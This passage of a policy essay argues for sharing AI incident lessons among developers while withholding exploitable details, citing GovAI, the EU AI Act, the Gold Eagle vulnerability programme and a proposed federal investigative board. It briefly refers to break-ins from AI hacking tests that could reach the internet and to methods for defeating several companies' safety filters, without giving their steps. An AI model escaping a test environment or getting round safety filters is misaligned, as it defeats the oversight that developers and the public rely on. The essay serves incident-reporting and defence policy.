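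Other developers need that information most. Anthropic searched its own test records for break-ins after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had told only a government office that kept the report secret, Anthropic might not have looked. This episode is the best evidence from 2026 that secrecy reduces safety.

Current arrangements don't reliably spread such lessons. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share them routinely across the industry. Article 78(5) of the AI Act does let European regulators pass information to their American counterparts, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Frontier Model Forum's members have an agreement to share information, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how they use it were unclear.

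Software security offers a partial model. Under the US government's Gold Eagle programme, agencies check reports of software flaws that AI models have found, remove duplicates and coordinate repairs with the software's makers. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the programme discloses the flaws through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. The programme is voluntary, and companies still face questions about liability and confidentiality. It also doesn't cover failures of an AI model's safeguards, which may be harder to repair than software flaws.

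For AI incidents, an agency could tell other developers the cause within days and withhold details that attackers could use. For example, it could advise developers to check that their hacking tests cannot reach the internet, which would give an attacker almost no help. A working method for defeating several companies' filters should go only to the developers that can block it and the officials handling the threat, at least until they have a defence. Some details of how an AI helped with weapons should probably stay secret permanently.

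The public can judge whether the reporting system works without learning how safeguards were bypassed. An agency could publish the number and type of incidents, how long developers took to detect and report them, and whether developers made the repairs they promised. It could withhold a category, or delay publishing it, when the category has so few cases that the figures would identify a victim or an intelligence operation.

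GovAI recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, including near misses, and follow-up to make sure developers carry out their plans to fix failures. Senator Ed Markey has proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A board with access to classified information could examine the developer's logs and the intelligence about the attacker, then publish an account that leaves out details an attacker could use.
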